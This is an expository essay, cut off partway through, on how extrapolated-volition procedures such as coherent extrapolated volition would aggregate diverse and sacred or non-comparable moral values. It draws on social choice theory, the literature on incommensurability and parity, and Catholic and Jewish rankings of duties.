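# Aggregating diverse moral values in extrapolated-volition procedures

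## What extrapolated volition is and where aggregation enters

An extrapolated-volition procedure is a way of deciding what to do on behalf of many people. Whoever runs it works out what each person would want if they knew more, had thought more and were more like the person they wish to be, then combines the answers into one guide for action. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would act on the points where humanity's extrapolated volitions agree.

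The proposal is an alternative to writing moral principles into a machine directly. Yudkowsky objects that any list of such principles will omit much of what people care about and make its writers' mistakes permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that describes a later version of the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. A machine built to follow what the Greeks would have wanted after fuller reflection might have avoided that mistake.

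Combining many wills is hard when some people hold certain obligations sacred and refuse to rank them against other goods. It is also hard because, as economists have proved, no rule for combining rankings can meet certain modest-looking requirements all at once. Both difficulties depend on what the procedure takes from each person.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky denies that a friend who knows this and hands over box A has helped Fred, who will be disappointed and wish he had chosen otherwise. Fred asked for box A only because he guessed wrong, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he decides on box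 A.

The correction here is too small to seem like extrapolation. Yudkowsky then asks what the same Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he cannot yet frame. Different possible future Freds would write different code. Yet the present Fred already has some relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

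Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that takes in facts about Fred's mind and the world and returns an account of Fred's volition. The name doesn't guarantee that the account is sensible, since, as he remarks, it could also apply to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The result depends on which changes the procedure makes to Fred, and four clauses in the definition of CEV specify those changes.

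### The four clauses

The clause "knew more" covers the boxes. It replaces false beliefs with true ones and supplies facts the person lacks.

"Thought faster" covers reasoning that the person has lacked the time or ability to do. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would see and prefer a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better as well as longer.

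The clause "were more the people we wished we were" extrapolates a person's desires in line with their ideals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts others and somebody must stop him. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred shrank as he wishes, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Because the clause applies each person's own standard, it would not remove the hatred from the extrapolated desires of a man who hated Steve and had no wish to be otherwise.

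The last clause, "had grown up farther together", adds other people to the extrapolation. People form their views by living and arguing with one another, and Yudkowsky does not want to know what someone would come to think in isolation. One person's extrapolated volition therefore depends partly on how the people around them develop.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a shorter list for a single person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. It also states a restriction that the 2004 clauses don't, which is that a sound extrapolation must exclude anything that changes a mind without giving it a reason, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. The test for distinguishing arguments from such influences is again one that the person would endorse. Yudkowsky's full definition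 also has phrases about extrapolating and interpreting our wishes as we would wish, which let the procedure rewrite itself.

### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

An extrapolation can go badly in several ways, and Yudkowsky defines three quantities to track them, which he warns are ad hoc. One is spread, which is unpredictability in the result. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and whether he will want it depends on things that are random, unknown or would take too much computation to work out, his volition about bananas is spread out. Another is muddle, which is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana when given one, but would complain indignantly that he had wanted one when not.

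Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps that led to it were. At short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in hindsight. At long distance, the present Fred could not understand his own volition. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stay at short distance and defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good.

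Coherence, unlike spread, muddle and distance, concerns many people at once. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread on the point at issue and face no strong disagreement. It increases when more people agree, and when they have stronger feelings or a more settled philosophy behind their wishes. It decreases when more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority is therefore not enough. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled preference held by 60%.

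He also wants the AI to require less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

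These definitions name the things that should count for and against agreement, but the paper gives no formula for combining the number of people, strength of feeling, muddle and spread into a verdict, and no scale for comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's. Yudkowsky also allows that a sound extrapolation might show that humanity wants nothing coherent, and he forbids the designers to force an answer in that case.

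Yudkowsky declared the text obsolete before he had finished it. Two days after writing the first version, he decided that he had confused a starting procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about coherence to the pleasant world, left open whether they also belonged in the starting procedure, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal target for an autonomous superintelligence, and keeps the principle that a few people with a strong preference can offset many with a weak one. But it reserves CEV for designers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks instead. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, Yudkowsky says more bluntly that an AI built to carry out CEV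 would have to learn something too complicated for anyone to teach it on the first try.

### Ideal-advisor theories

Philosophers were appealing to the preferences of idealised people long before 2004. Jason Kawall notes that readers have found the approach in David Hume and Adam Smith, and Henry Sidgwick described a man's good in 1874 as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Twentieth-century philosophers developed the approach into a family of ideal-advisor theories, which hold that what suitably idealised people would prefer determines the moral facts. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) sets out the main versions.

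Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. In 1979, Richard Brandt started from people's actual desires and kept those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to mind. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives.

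Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives an account of what is good for one person that closely resembles the story of the boxes. Lonnie, travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full information about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. He considers what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, because his own needs differ from Lonnie's. He doesn't need more information, for example, as Lonnie does. Railton later gave an account of moral wrongness based on people in general instead of one person. On this account, an act is wrong if "we", fully informed and giving impartial weight to everyone's well-being, would disapprove of allowing it in our basic scheme of cooperation.

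Michael Smith's 1994 theory concerns reasons for action in general. According to it, there is a reason to do something in given circumstances only if all fully rational agents would converge in wanting it done in those circumstances.

CEV differs from these theories in purpose. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, point out that a theory of what value consists in has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV is a technique for finding out what people value and can be approximate. In the discussion beneath that paper, Yudkowsky gave the example of a chess program, which can use an instruction to reach positions that a given test counts as won, even if it can only approximate the best play, but can't use an instruction to make good moves. Ideal-advisor theories appealed to him because adding knowledge to a model of someone's decisions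 and running it for longer sounds like something a computer could do. He granted that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that getting consistent advice from it would not be trivial. The difference in purpose is less sharp than Muehlhauser and Williamson make it, though, since Arbital also presents extrapolated volition as an account of what the word "right" refers to.

A difference in starting preferences matters more for what follows. Adler admits only impartial moral preferences, while CEV starts from everything a person wants, including selfish wishes, and removes only what that person would want removed.

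### Extrapolating each person, then combining the results

Any procedure of this kind must extrapolate each person's volition and combine the results into one answer. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish Personal CEV from Global CEV, and suggest that the global question may be unanswerable until the personal one is at least partly answered. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which restates Yudkowsky's idea for researchers in machine ethics, includes a variant that separates the two steps most cleanly. In this variant, the designers first extrapolate every individual's preferences fully. The extrapolated people then negotiate a combined utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes that the AI will try to raise.

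Yudkowsky's own version doesn't fully separate extrapolation from aggregation. People grow up together in the extrapolation, so some of the aggregation happens while they are still changing. He also writes that the AI would estimate the volition of a population, approximating the ideal of modelling each individual in detail. Aggregation is still needed if the people in the model disagree when the extrapolation stops, because something must determine how their disagreement affects what the AI does.

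Ideal-advisor theories face the same gap, and Adler finds it curious that metaethicists have given it no sustained discussion. If there is one advisor, moral facts follow that person's preferences. If there are several, the theorist must either show that idealisation would lead them all to the same preferences or say what the moral facts are when it does not. Brandt noticed the problem and suggested defining wrongness by the code that "I" would support if fully rational, in case not all rational people would support the same one. Smith rejected this solution because it would make what I have reason to do depend on the desires I happened to start with, and his own theory depends on convergence.

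David Sobel objected in 1994 that even one person may have several idealised advisors who disagree, since the person's idealised self at thirty may give different advice from the one at sixty. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this is as much a problem for Personal CEV as for the older theories.

Arbital's proposed response to disagreement is that the AI should not intervene where extrapolated volitions fail to cohere. For example, people agree that they do not want a machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the choice of toppings alone. This works well for pizza because each person can order their own. It works less well when several people want to use the same piece of land in different ways, because whatever happens to the land affects all of them.

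### Rankings, profiles and aggregation rules

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual judgements into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in the nineteenth, and credits Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black with its modern form.

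Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" in some person's view. Three relations follow:

- x ≻ y, "x is better than y", holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x.
- x ∼ y, "x and y are equally good", holds when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x.
- x ∥ y, "x and y are non-comparable", holds when neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x.

A ranking is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if x ≽ z holds whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z do. A ranking with both properties is a quasi-ordering, and if it also compares every pair of options, it is a complete ranking. Adler allows his idealised advisors to leave some pairs unranked, because he finds the arguments for permitting this powerful, but he requires their rankings to be transitive.

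Each of n people has a ranking of the options, and the list of these rankings, (≽₁, ≽₂, …, ≽ₙ), is a profile. An aggregation rule is a function F that assigns one collective ranking, F(≽₁, ≽₂, …, ≽ₙ), to every profile in its domain, which is the set of profiles the rule must handle. If idealised people were bound to agree, the domain would contain only profiles in which everyone has the same ranking, and F would just return that ranking. Without that guarantee, the domain grows quickly. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways without ties or gaps, so four people can produce 24⁴ = 331,776 profiles, not counting those in which someone declines to compare two options. Because a rule specifies a collective ranking for every profile in its domain, theorists can prove things about rules without knowing what anybody actually thinks.

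A ranking shows that someone prefers x to y but not by how much. Yudkowsky's remark about the 60% and the 10% therefore depends on information that a profile of rankings does not contain, the strength of each preference.

### The hill

A small invented case lets us compare rules. A hill holds ancestral graves, and four things might happen to it.

| Option | What happens | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
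| K | The hill stays untouched, and the money funds clinics elsewhere | 60 |
| M | The graves move with full rites, and a small hospital goes up on the hill | 50 |
| H | A large hospital goes up over the graves | 100 |
| W | The hill becomes a rubbish tip | 0 |

Four people have a view on it. Suppose these are the views they hold after extrapolation, when they know all the figures, have heard one another's arguments, and are each as much the person they wish to be as the procedure can make them. The example assumes that reflection would leave them this far apart, though whether it really would is a question about convergence.

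| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Amina | K ≻ M ≻ H ≻ W |
| Boris | H ≻ K ≻ M ≻ W |
| Chitra | M ≻ H ≻ K ≻ W |
| Dara | K ≻ M ≻ W and H ≻ W, with K ∥ H and M ∥ H |

Amina puts the graves before any number of lives, so she would rank K above H even if the large hospital saved a million people a year. Boris ranks the options by lives saved, from most to fewest, using the last column of the options table. Chitra wants care close to home and rites for the dead. M provides both, H provides the care but not the rites, and K puts the care elsewhere.

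Dara holds the duties to the dead and to the sick equally binding. K fulfils both duties better than M, because it leaves the graves where they are and saves ten more lives, so Dara can rank the two without weighing one duty against the other. H would save forty more lives than K but would build over the dead. Dara will not say that either H or K is better, but this does not mean that Dara considers them equal. If K and H were equally good, and H and M were too, transitivity would make K and M equally good, and Dara is sure that K is better.

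All four people rank W last. In Yudkowsky's terms, this clear, shared "no" is the kind of coherence an AI could act on most readily. The four have no such agreement about the other three options. Even ranking K over M, which Amina, Boris and Dara all accept, conflicts with Chitra's first choice. Dara's ranking is also incomplete, and Arrow's framework accepts only complete rankings. Adler extends the framework to quasi-orderings, so the profile can include Dara's ranking without filling in the comparisons Dara refuses to make.

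## What it means for obligations to be sacred or non-comparable

Amina and Dara might both call the duty to the dead sacred but mean different things by it. Amina can rank any two plans for the hill, while Dara leaves some pairs unranked. Other people who call a duty sacred mean that there are acts they must never do themselves, whatever anyone else does. Some object to being asked to compare at all. Questions about the hill can bring out each of these attitudes, and one person may hold several.

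| Structure | Question | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | How many lives would H have to save to be better than K? | No number would be enough, and K is better |
| Gap in the ranking | You say that neither K nor H is better. Would H be better if it saved one more life? | No |
| Parity | You say that neither is better when H saves 100 lives. Would K be better if H saved only 61? | Yes, because one life more than K saves can't make up for the graves |
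| Side constraint | Would you dig up one grave to stop other people digging up five? | No, although five is worse |
| Refusal to compare | How many lives is a grave worth? | Nobody should ask that |

### Lexical priority leaves no gap

In 1986 the philosopher James Griffin used the word "trumping" for rankings like Amina's, in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. He also described a milder pattern, "discontinuity", in which only a large enough amount of the first value outweighs any amount of the second. Someone might let builders disturb one neglected grave to build a hospital but refuse to give up a whole burial ground to save any number of lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Griffin counted both patterns as kinds of incommensurability.

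That label is misleading in Amina's case, because she compares everything. She also cares about lives, and would pick the plan that saved more of them if two plans treated the graves alike. An aggregation rule that accepts only complete rankings can use hers unchanged, though this doesn't settle whether a single numerical scale could express it.

### The small-improvement argument

Dara's certainty that K is better than M has already ruled out a tie between K and H. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) gives a more general argument for such gaps, which she calls the small-improvement argument and credits to Ronald de Sousa. It needs only K, H and a slightly better version of H, called H⁺, which is also a hospital built over the graves but saves 101 lives a year instead of 100.

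1. Dara judges that neither K nor H is better than the other.
2. Dara judges that H⁺ is better than H, since it treats the graves the same way and saves one more life.
3. Dara does not judge that H⁺ is better than K.
4. Suppose that K and H were equally good. H⁺ would then be better than something exactly as good as K, so by transitivity it would be better than K, which contradicts step 3.

Dara therefore does not consider K and H equally good, and since neither is better, K ∥ H. If Dara were indifferent between them, one extra life would have decided the choice.

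The usual objection is that steps 1 and 3 might only reflect Dara's ignorance, because K may really be better or worse than H without Dara being able to tell which. Chang replies that in some cases there is nothing to be ignorant of. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Chang allows that few moral questions are like this. For the rest, she describes a committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. Its members have positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who says they are mistaken must explain why careful people go wrong in this way so regularly.

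She also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Take two very different careers, and suppose that adding one dollar to the first career's salary could never turn it from the worse career into the better one. Now raise that salary gradually from a level at which the first career is clearly worse to one at which it is clearly better. At some salary along the way, it must be neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make the first career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would turn it from worse to better, contradicting the supposition.

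The ignorance objection is weaker for an extrapolated person than for an ordinary one. Dara already knows all the figures for the hill, so any remaining ignorance would have to be about a moral truth that more facts and thought had failed to reveal. Even if there is such a truth, an aggregation rule works from Dara's ranking, which still has a gap.

### Whether the gap is only vagueness

Raising a salary one dollar at a time resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that the two are alike because "better" is a vague word, and that apparent gaps in the betterness relation are its borderline cases.

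Versions of the large hospital could save 61 lives a year, 62, 63 and so on. Someone who weighs lives against graves will think the smallest of these definitely worse than K and a vast one definitely better. At some sizes in between, neither verdict will seem right. If there is a real gap, it is false at those sizes that either option is better. On Broome's reading, it is indeterminate which is better, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome treats a vague relation as a set of precise ones, its "sharpenings", and counts a comparison as definitely true only if it holds on every sharpening. The hospital might become better than K at 90 lives on one sharpening and at 150 on another. A hospital that saves 100 lives is then better than K on the first but not on the second, and the same is true of one that saves 101. Vagueness would therefore produce the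 reactions that the small-improvement argument describes.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument, based on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, while it is unsettled whether Y is better than X, then Y must be better. This "collapsing principle" would rule out real gaps alongside vague ones. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any that isn't large for a holiday and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large, but a parallel comparison with China implies that France is definitely not large.

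Broome's main argument now concerns choice, and he takes his example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. On the first day he could travel fairly safely, but he decides to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to leave. He ends up making a journey that is definitely worse than the one he could have made the day before. If staying is definitely incomparable with both journeys, each decision was permissible and nobody can say where he went wrong. Broome thinks we can explain the mistake better if we treat the comparison as vague. However we make it precise, either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous journey. So one of the student's decisions was definitely wrong, even though it may be indeterminate which.

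Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that these cases are not cases of vagueness. If it is indeterminate whether a man is bald and someone must put him on one of two lists, tossing a coin settles the matter. But if someone tosses a coin to decide whether a career in banking is better than one in interior design, the question of how the two careers compare remains as open as before. Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute this to anxiety about high stakes, but Chang finds the same open question when a teacher has to decide which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful.

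Chang also denies that Sartre's student needs correcting. Someone who chooses design over banking with a bonus, and later chooses banking without it, has changed direction at a financial cost. Chang thinks people should be free to do that, and that the point of hard choices is to give them that freedom. She adds that Broome relies on arranging all versions of an option along a smooth scale from worse to better, which isn't always possible because a small change can introduce a new consideration or upset the balance between existing ones.

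Chang's point about coin tosses applies well to the hill, since no toss would tell Dara whether building over the graves was right. Chang's defence of changing course is more convincing about careers than about public decisions. If an authority rejects H on Monday for the sake of the graves, then on Tuesday gives up K for a hospital on the same spot that saves only 90 lives a year, it has lost ten lives a year and gained nothing, and it is hard to see how that serves anyone's freedom. Chang's worry about scales doesn't help Dara much either, because lives saved per year do form a scale.

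Broome's reading would change what an aggregation rule has to work with. Exactly three complete rankings without ties fill Dara's gaps and keep everything Dara affirms:

- K ≻ M ≻ H ≻ W, which is Amina's ranking
- K ≻ H ≻ M ≻ W
- H ≻ K ≻ M ≻ W, which is Boris's ranking

Amina lets the duty to the sick give way, while Boris lets the duty to the dead give way. If Dara's comparisons are vague, the procedure could treat it as indeterminate for Dara which of them is right. Dara might well object, because Dara thinks both are wrong. In general, though, one need not choose between reading such cases as real gaps and reading them as vague comparisons. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructs a formal model of value relations that includes both.

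### Parity

Chang also denies that K and H must be incomparable if they are neither equal nor ranked. She thinks that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo are in the same league for creativity, even though neither was more creative than the other and they weren't equally creative.

Chang argues that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart through a chain of small steps. She describes a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless sculptor she names Talentlessi, each slightly less accomplished than the last in a single respect. Talentlessi is clearly comparable with Mozart, because he is worse. Chang then assumes that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair of very different things into an incomparable one. Applying this assumption at each step back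 up the series, she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart as well. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that Chang's defence of the term as precise fails.

Chang limits the argument to cases in which people compare things by balancing one respect against another. It doesn't apply when they compare things by applying a rule. Suppose nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, and one situation is better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. A situation in which your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 is then incomparable with one in which yours is 9 and mine is 10. But if your well-being in the second situation rises to 10, that situation becomes better than the first, so one small change has made an incomparable pair comparable.

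Dara's ranking of the four plans fits a rule of this kind. Dara ranks one plan above another when it does at least as well by both duties and better by one of them, and otherwise does not rank them. A hospital over the graves that saved only 60 lives would be worse than K, which saves as many and leaves the dead alone. If the hospital saved 61, Dara would no longer rank the two, and if Dara follows only this rule, that would still be true at a million. The abrupt change at 61 indicates a gap, because a person for whom K and H were on a par would still say at 61 lives that K was better, and would stop saying so only when the hospital saved enough to be a serious rival.

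The notation for rankings is the same for options that are on a par and options that don't compare at all. When two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so they satisfy the definition of x ∥ y just as Dara's options do. The two relations may have different consequences for choice. Chang believes that nobody can justify choosing between options that don't compare at all, whereas someone who finds two options on a par may commit to one and so give herself a new reason for it. Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other. On that view, Dara would be justified in choosing either K or H, whichever relation held.

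### The new natural law thesis

The new natural lawyers, such as John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, think that gaps in comparability are nearly everywhere. They name seven or eight basic goods: life and health, play, knowledge, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion (understood as harmony with God), practical reasonableness and, in later versions, marriage. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, Robert Koons quotes all three as denying that one basic good, considered as such, can be better than another. Finnis finds gaps even within a single good. He writes that a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains are incommensurable because each appeals in some way that the other doesn't.

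These philosophers have two main reasons for holding such a strong thesis. First, it would defeat consequentialism, which tells people to produce the most good overall, because without a common measure there would be no such thing as the most good. Second, free choice seems to require it. They argue that if a person saw that one option was plainly better, it would be unintelligible for her to choose the other.

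They think a person can still have grounds for choosing between non-comparable options. She can go by her feelings or by commitments she has already made. She can also reject an option because it would violate a moral norm, or give priority to a good that the other depends on. For example, she might protect her life because she can't enjoy music without it.

Koons accepts that some goods can't be ranked against each other but finds no good argument that this is true of all of them. Rejecting consequentialism doesn't require that claim, since there are other reasons to reject it, such as the plausibility of absolute prohibitions. The argument from free choice shows at most that the ranking has gaps where people choose freely, and people might choose freely only because they don't know which option is better. As a counterexample, he says that anyone thinking clearly can see that saving an innocent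 child's life matters more than a trivial amusement, although life and play are different basic goods.

He is just as critical of how the new natural lawyers let people choose. A person who consults her feelings must choose between what attracts her now, what will please her most later and what she will regret least. Each of these is another good that can't be ranked against the rest. A past commitment doesn't help if, as Finnis allows, she can reasonably change her priorities.

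Koons proposes that, other things being equal, a nearly perfect example of one good is better than a marginal example of another. Chang similarly observes that people can almost always compare a pitiful instance of one kind with a superb instance of another. Both claims count against applying Dara's rule without exception. If H saved a million lives a year and disturbed one forgotten grave, it would be hard to keep saying that neither plan was better. The original case is different because neither saving forty lives a year nor preserving a whole ancestral burial ground is a pitiful instance of its kind.

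An aggregation rule doesn't have to settle who is right about the goods. If extrapolation changed neither side's view, a new natural lawyer would contribute a ranking with many gaps, Koons would contribute one with few, and the rule would have to accept both.

### Duties about one's own acts

Some people who call a duty sacred treat it as a side constraint, a limit on how they may act, rather than as a way of ranking outcomes. *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values* (McPherson 2017) collects examples. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that Hebrew and Christian ethics characteristically forbids certain things whatever the consequences, such as choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good. Aristotle held that a person should die rather than commit certain acts, such as killing one's mother.

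Duties like these are usually agent-relative, meaning they give each person a different aim. Suppose a woman can stop five other people from breaking their oaths only by breaking her own. If her duty were to see that people keep their oaths, she would have to break hers, since one broken oath is better than five. An agent-relative duty requires her to keep her own. She may agree that five broken oaths are worse than one, and regret them, but still believe she may not break hers to prevent them.

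Giving oaths lexical priority wouldn't capture what she believes. Someone who put keeping oaths before every other good would still rank one broken oath above five, and would break the one to prevent the five. The woman could rank the two outcomes the same way and still refuse to break her oath, so a procedure that used only her ranking would misrepresent her as wanting to break it.

One remedy is to specify who did what in each outcome. The woman can then rank "I break my oath" below "five others break theirs". But if the five accept the same principle, each of them will rank these two outcomes the other way round, and the profile will record disagreement among six people who hold the same moral view. Another remedy is to rank acts instead of outcomes. Chang points out that people can compare options by how well each one respects a value or fulfils a duty, not only by which state of affairs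 is best.

Either remedy requires information about whose act is in question. If an AI moved the graves on everyone's behalf, a person whose duty was never to disturb a grave with her own hands might not object on the basis of that duty. A person who thought the AI acted in her name might feel that she had broken her duty. The table of options lists only what happens to the hill and how many lives each plan saves, so these two people could rank K, M, H and W identically.

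### Refusing to compare

Joseph Raz imagines a person who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that believing companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of what it takes to be a companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and he doesn't think they are. A person who would name a price may have a good life of another kind, but is not capable of that relationship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the refusal to compare helps to constitute the good. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

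Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar position by arguing that when a comparison has no practical use, the statement that one good is better than the other is neither true nor false. If the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship, she says, you will ask what you owe your mother and your friend, and ranking their overall value would serve no purpose. Chang answers that people sometimes do have to compare such goods. The hill is such a case, because something will happen to it whether or not anyone finds the comparison useful.

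Paul Katsafanas (2022), in *Philosophy of Devotion*, gives the most exact account of refusal. A value is sacred to a person, in his sense, if it meets three conditions:

- It is inviolable: the person may not sacrifice it for an ordinary value, whatever the quantities.
- It is incontestable: the person may not even contemplate trading it for most other values.
- It is dialectically invulnerable: the person may think about objections to it, but doesn't stake her commitment on how the argument turns out.

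The first condition resembles lexical priority, but the other two concern how a person thinks and would not appear in any ranking. Katsafanas argues that holding a value sacred differs from giving it a very high weight. Peter Singer gives human life enormous value but accepts some trade-offs, whereas Catholic teaching treats it as inviolable. If the Church merely gave life somewhat more weight than Singer does, then the value Singer places on a life plus some number of apples would equal the value the Church places on a life, which Katsafanas finds absurd as an account of their disagreement. He also argues that it can be rational to refuse to compare things that are comparable. This separates his view from Dara's, since Dara looks for a ranking of K and H and finds none. A person with a sacred value in Katsafanas's sense might be able to rank them but believes she ought not to try.

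Her volition is hard to extrapolate because the obvious way to learn her ranking is to work out what she would choose in hypothetical trades, and she thinks it wrong to contemplate those trades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suspects that everyone would accept some of them under enough pressure, but a procedure that inferred her ranking from forced choices would rely on comparisons she rejects. If the procedure instead left her ranking blank, it would treat her as if she were Dara.

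### Rankings inside two religious traditions

A duty that a religion holds sacred may have any of these structures, and a single tradition often combines several. Catholic teaching on human life is an example. In the 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*, Pope John Paul II wrote that the direct and voluntary killing of an innocent person is always gravely immoral. This is a side constraint because it forbids an act even when the act would have good results.

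The Catholic Church does, however, weigh life against other goods when it describes the duty to preserve life, although it calls life sacred here too. Katsafanas cites the 2009 edition of the United States bishops' directives for Catholic health care, which require patients to accept treatment that offers a reasonable hope of benefit without excessive burden to them or excessive expense to their family or community, but allow them to decline any other treatment. Knowing only that Catholics regard life as sacred is therefore not enough to predict how a Catholic would rank two hospital budgets.

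Jewish law explicitly ranks duties. According to the Babylonian Talmud, saving a life overrides the Sabbath, even when the danger is uncertain. The rabbis quoted in the tractate Yoma give several reasons. One is that a person should break one Sabbath to save someone who may then keep many, which treats Sabbath observance as a goal measured by the number of Sabbaths kept. Another rabbi, Samuel, cites the verse in Leviticus which says that people shall live by the commandments, and adds that they are not to die by them. His reason gives life priority without counting anything. The Talmud prefers it because it also applies when the rescue might fail and no further Sabbaths would follow.

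The priority of life has limits. The tractate Sanhedrin records a ruling that a person under threat of death may break any commandment except the prohibitions on idolatry, forbidden sexual relations and bloodshed, which the person must die rather than violate. A Jew who follows these rules can therefore hold both the Sabbath and human life sacred and still know which takes priority when they conflict.

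The prohibition on bloodshed also limits what people may do to save others. The Tosefta, an early rabbinic collection, discusses travellers whose attackers demand that they hand over any one of them to be killed, and threaten to kill them all if they refuse. Under its ruling, they must all accept death rather than hand anyone over. Counting lives would favour surrendering someone, since that person will die in either case. Much like the woman with the oath, the travellers can agree that one death is a better outcome than many and still be forbidden to bring it about.

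## Whether better information and reflection would remove sacred values

If reflection led everyone to the same ranking, an aggregation rule would hardly be needed. Adler uses the term "Ordering Convergence" for the assumption that idealised people must agree in this way.

Agreement of this kind wouldn't necessarily remove sacred values. Everyone might come to think, like Amina, that the graves matter more than any number of lives. Or everyone might come to rank the four plans as Dara does, leaving the same pairs unranked. Adler points out that a rule could then still rank K above H, although nobody does, unless the theorist adds an axiom that options stay non-comparable if all the advisors find them so. Convergence is therefore a separate question from the survival of sacred values, though many of the same arguments bear on both.

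### Smith's argument that rational people must agree

Michael Smith's claim that reasons depend on convergence among fully rational people leaves open the possibility that such people agree about nothing and so have no reasons at all. But Smith also argues that they would agree. On his account, a fully rational person suffers from no physical or emotional disturbance, has every relevant true belief and no false ones, and has desires that form a coherent, justifiable whole. As Adler reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

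1. Fully rational people can justify their desires.
2. A justification is something that other people could also see to be a justification.
3. Two fully rational people have the same information, reason equally well, and know this about each other.
4. Suppose that their desires differed. Each would know that someone with the same facts and the same skill had considered the justification and still wanted something else. Neither could then claim to have a justification that others could see, which contradicts the first two premises.

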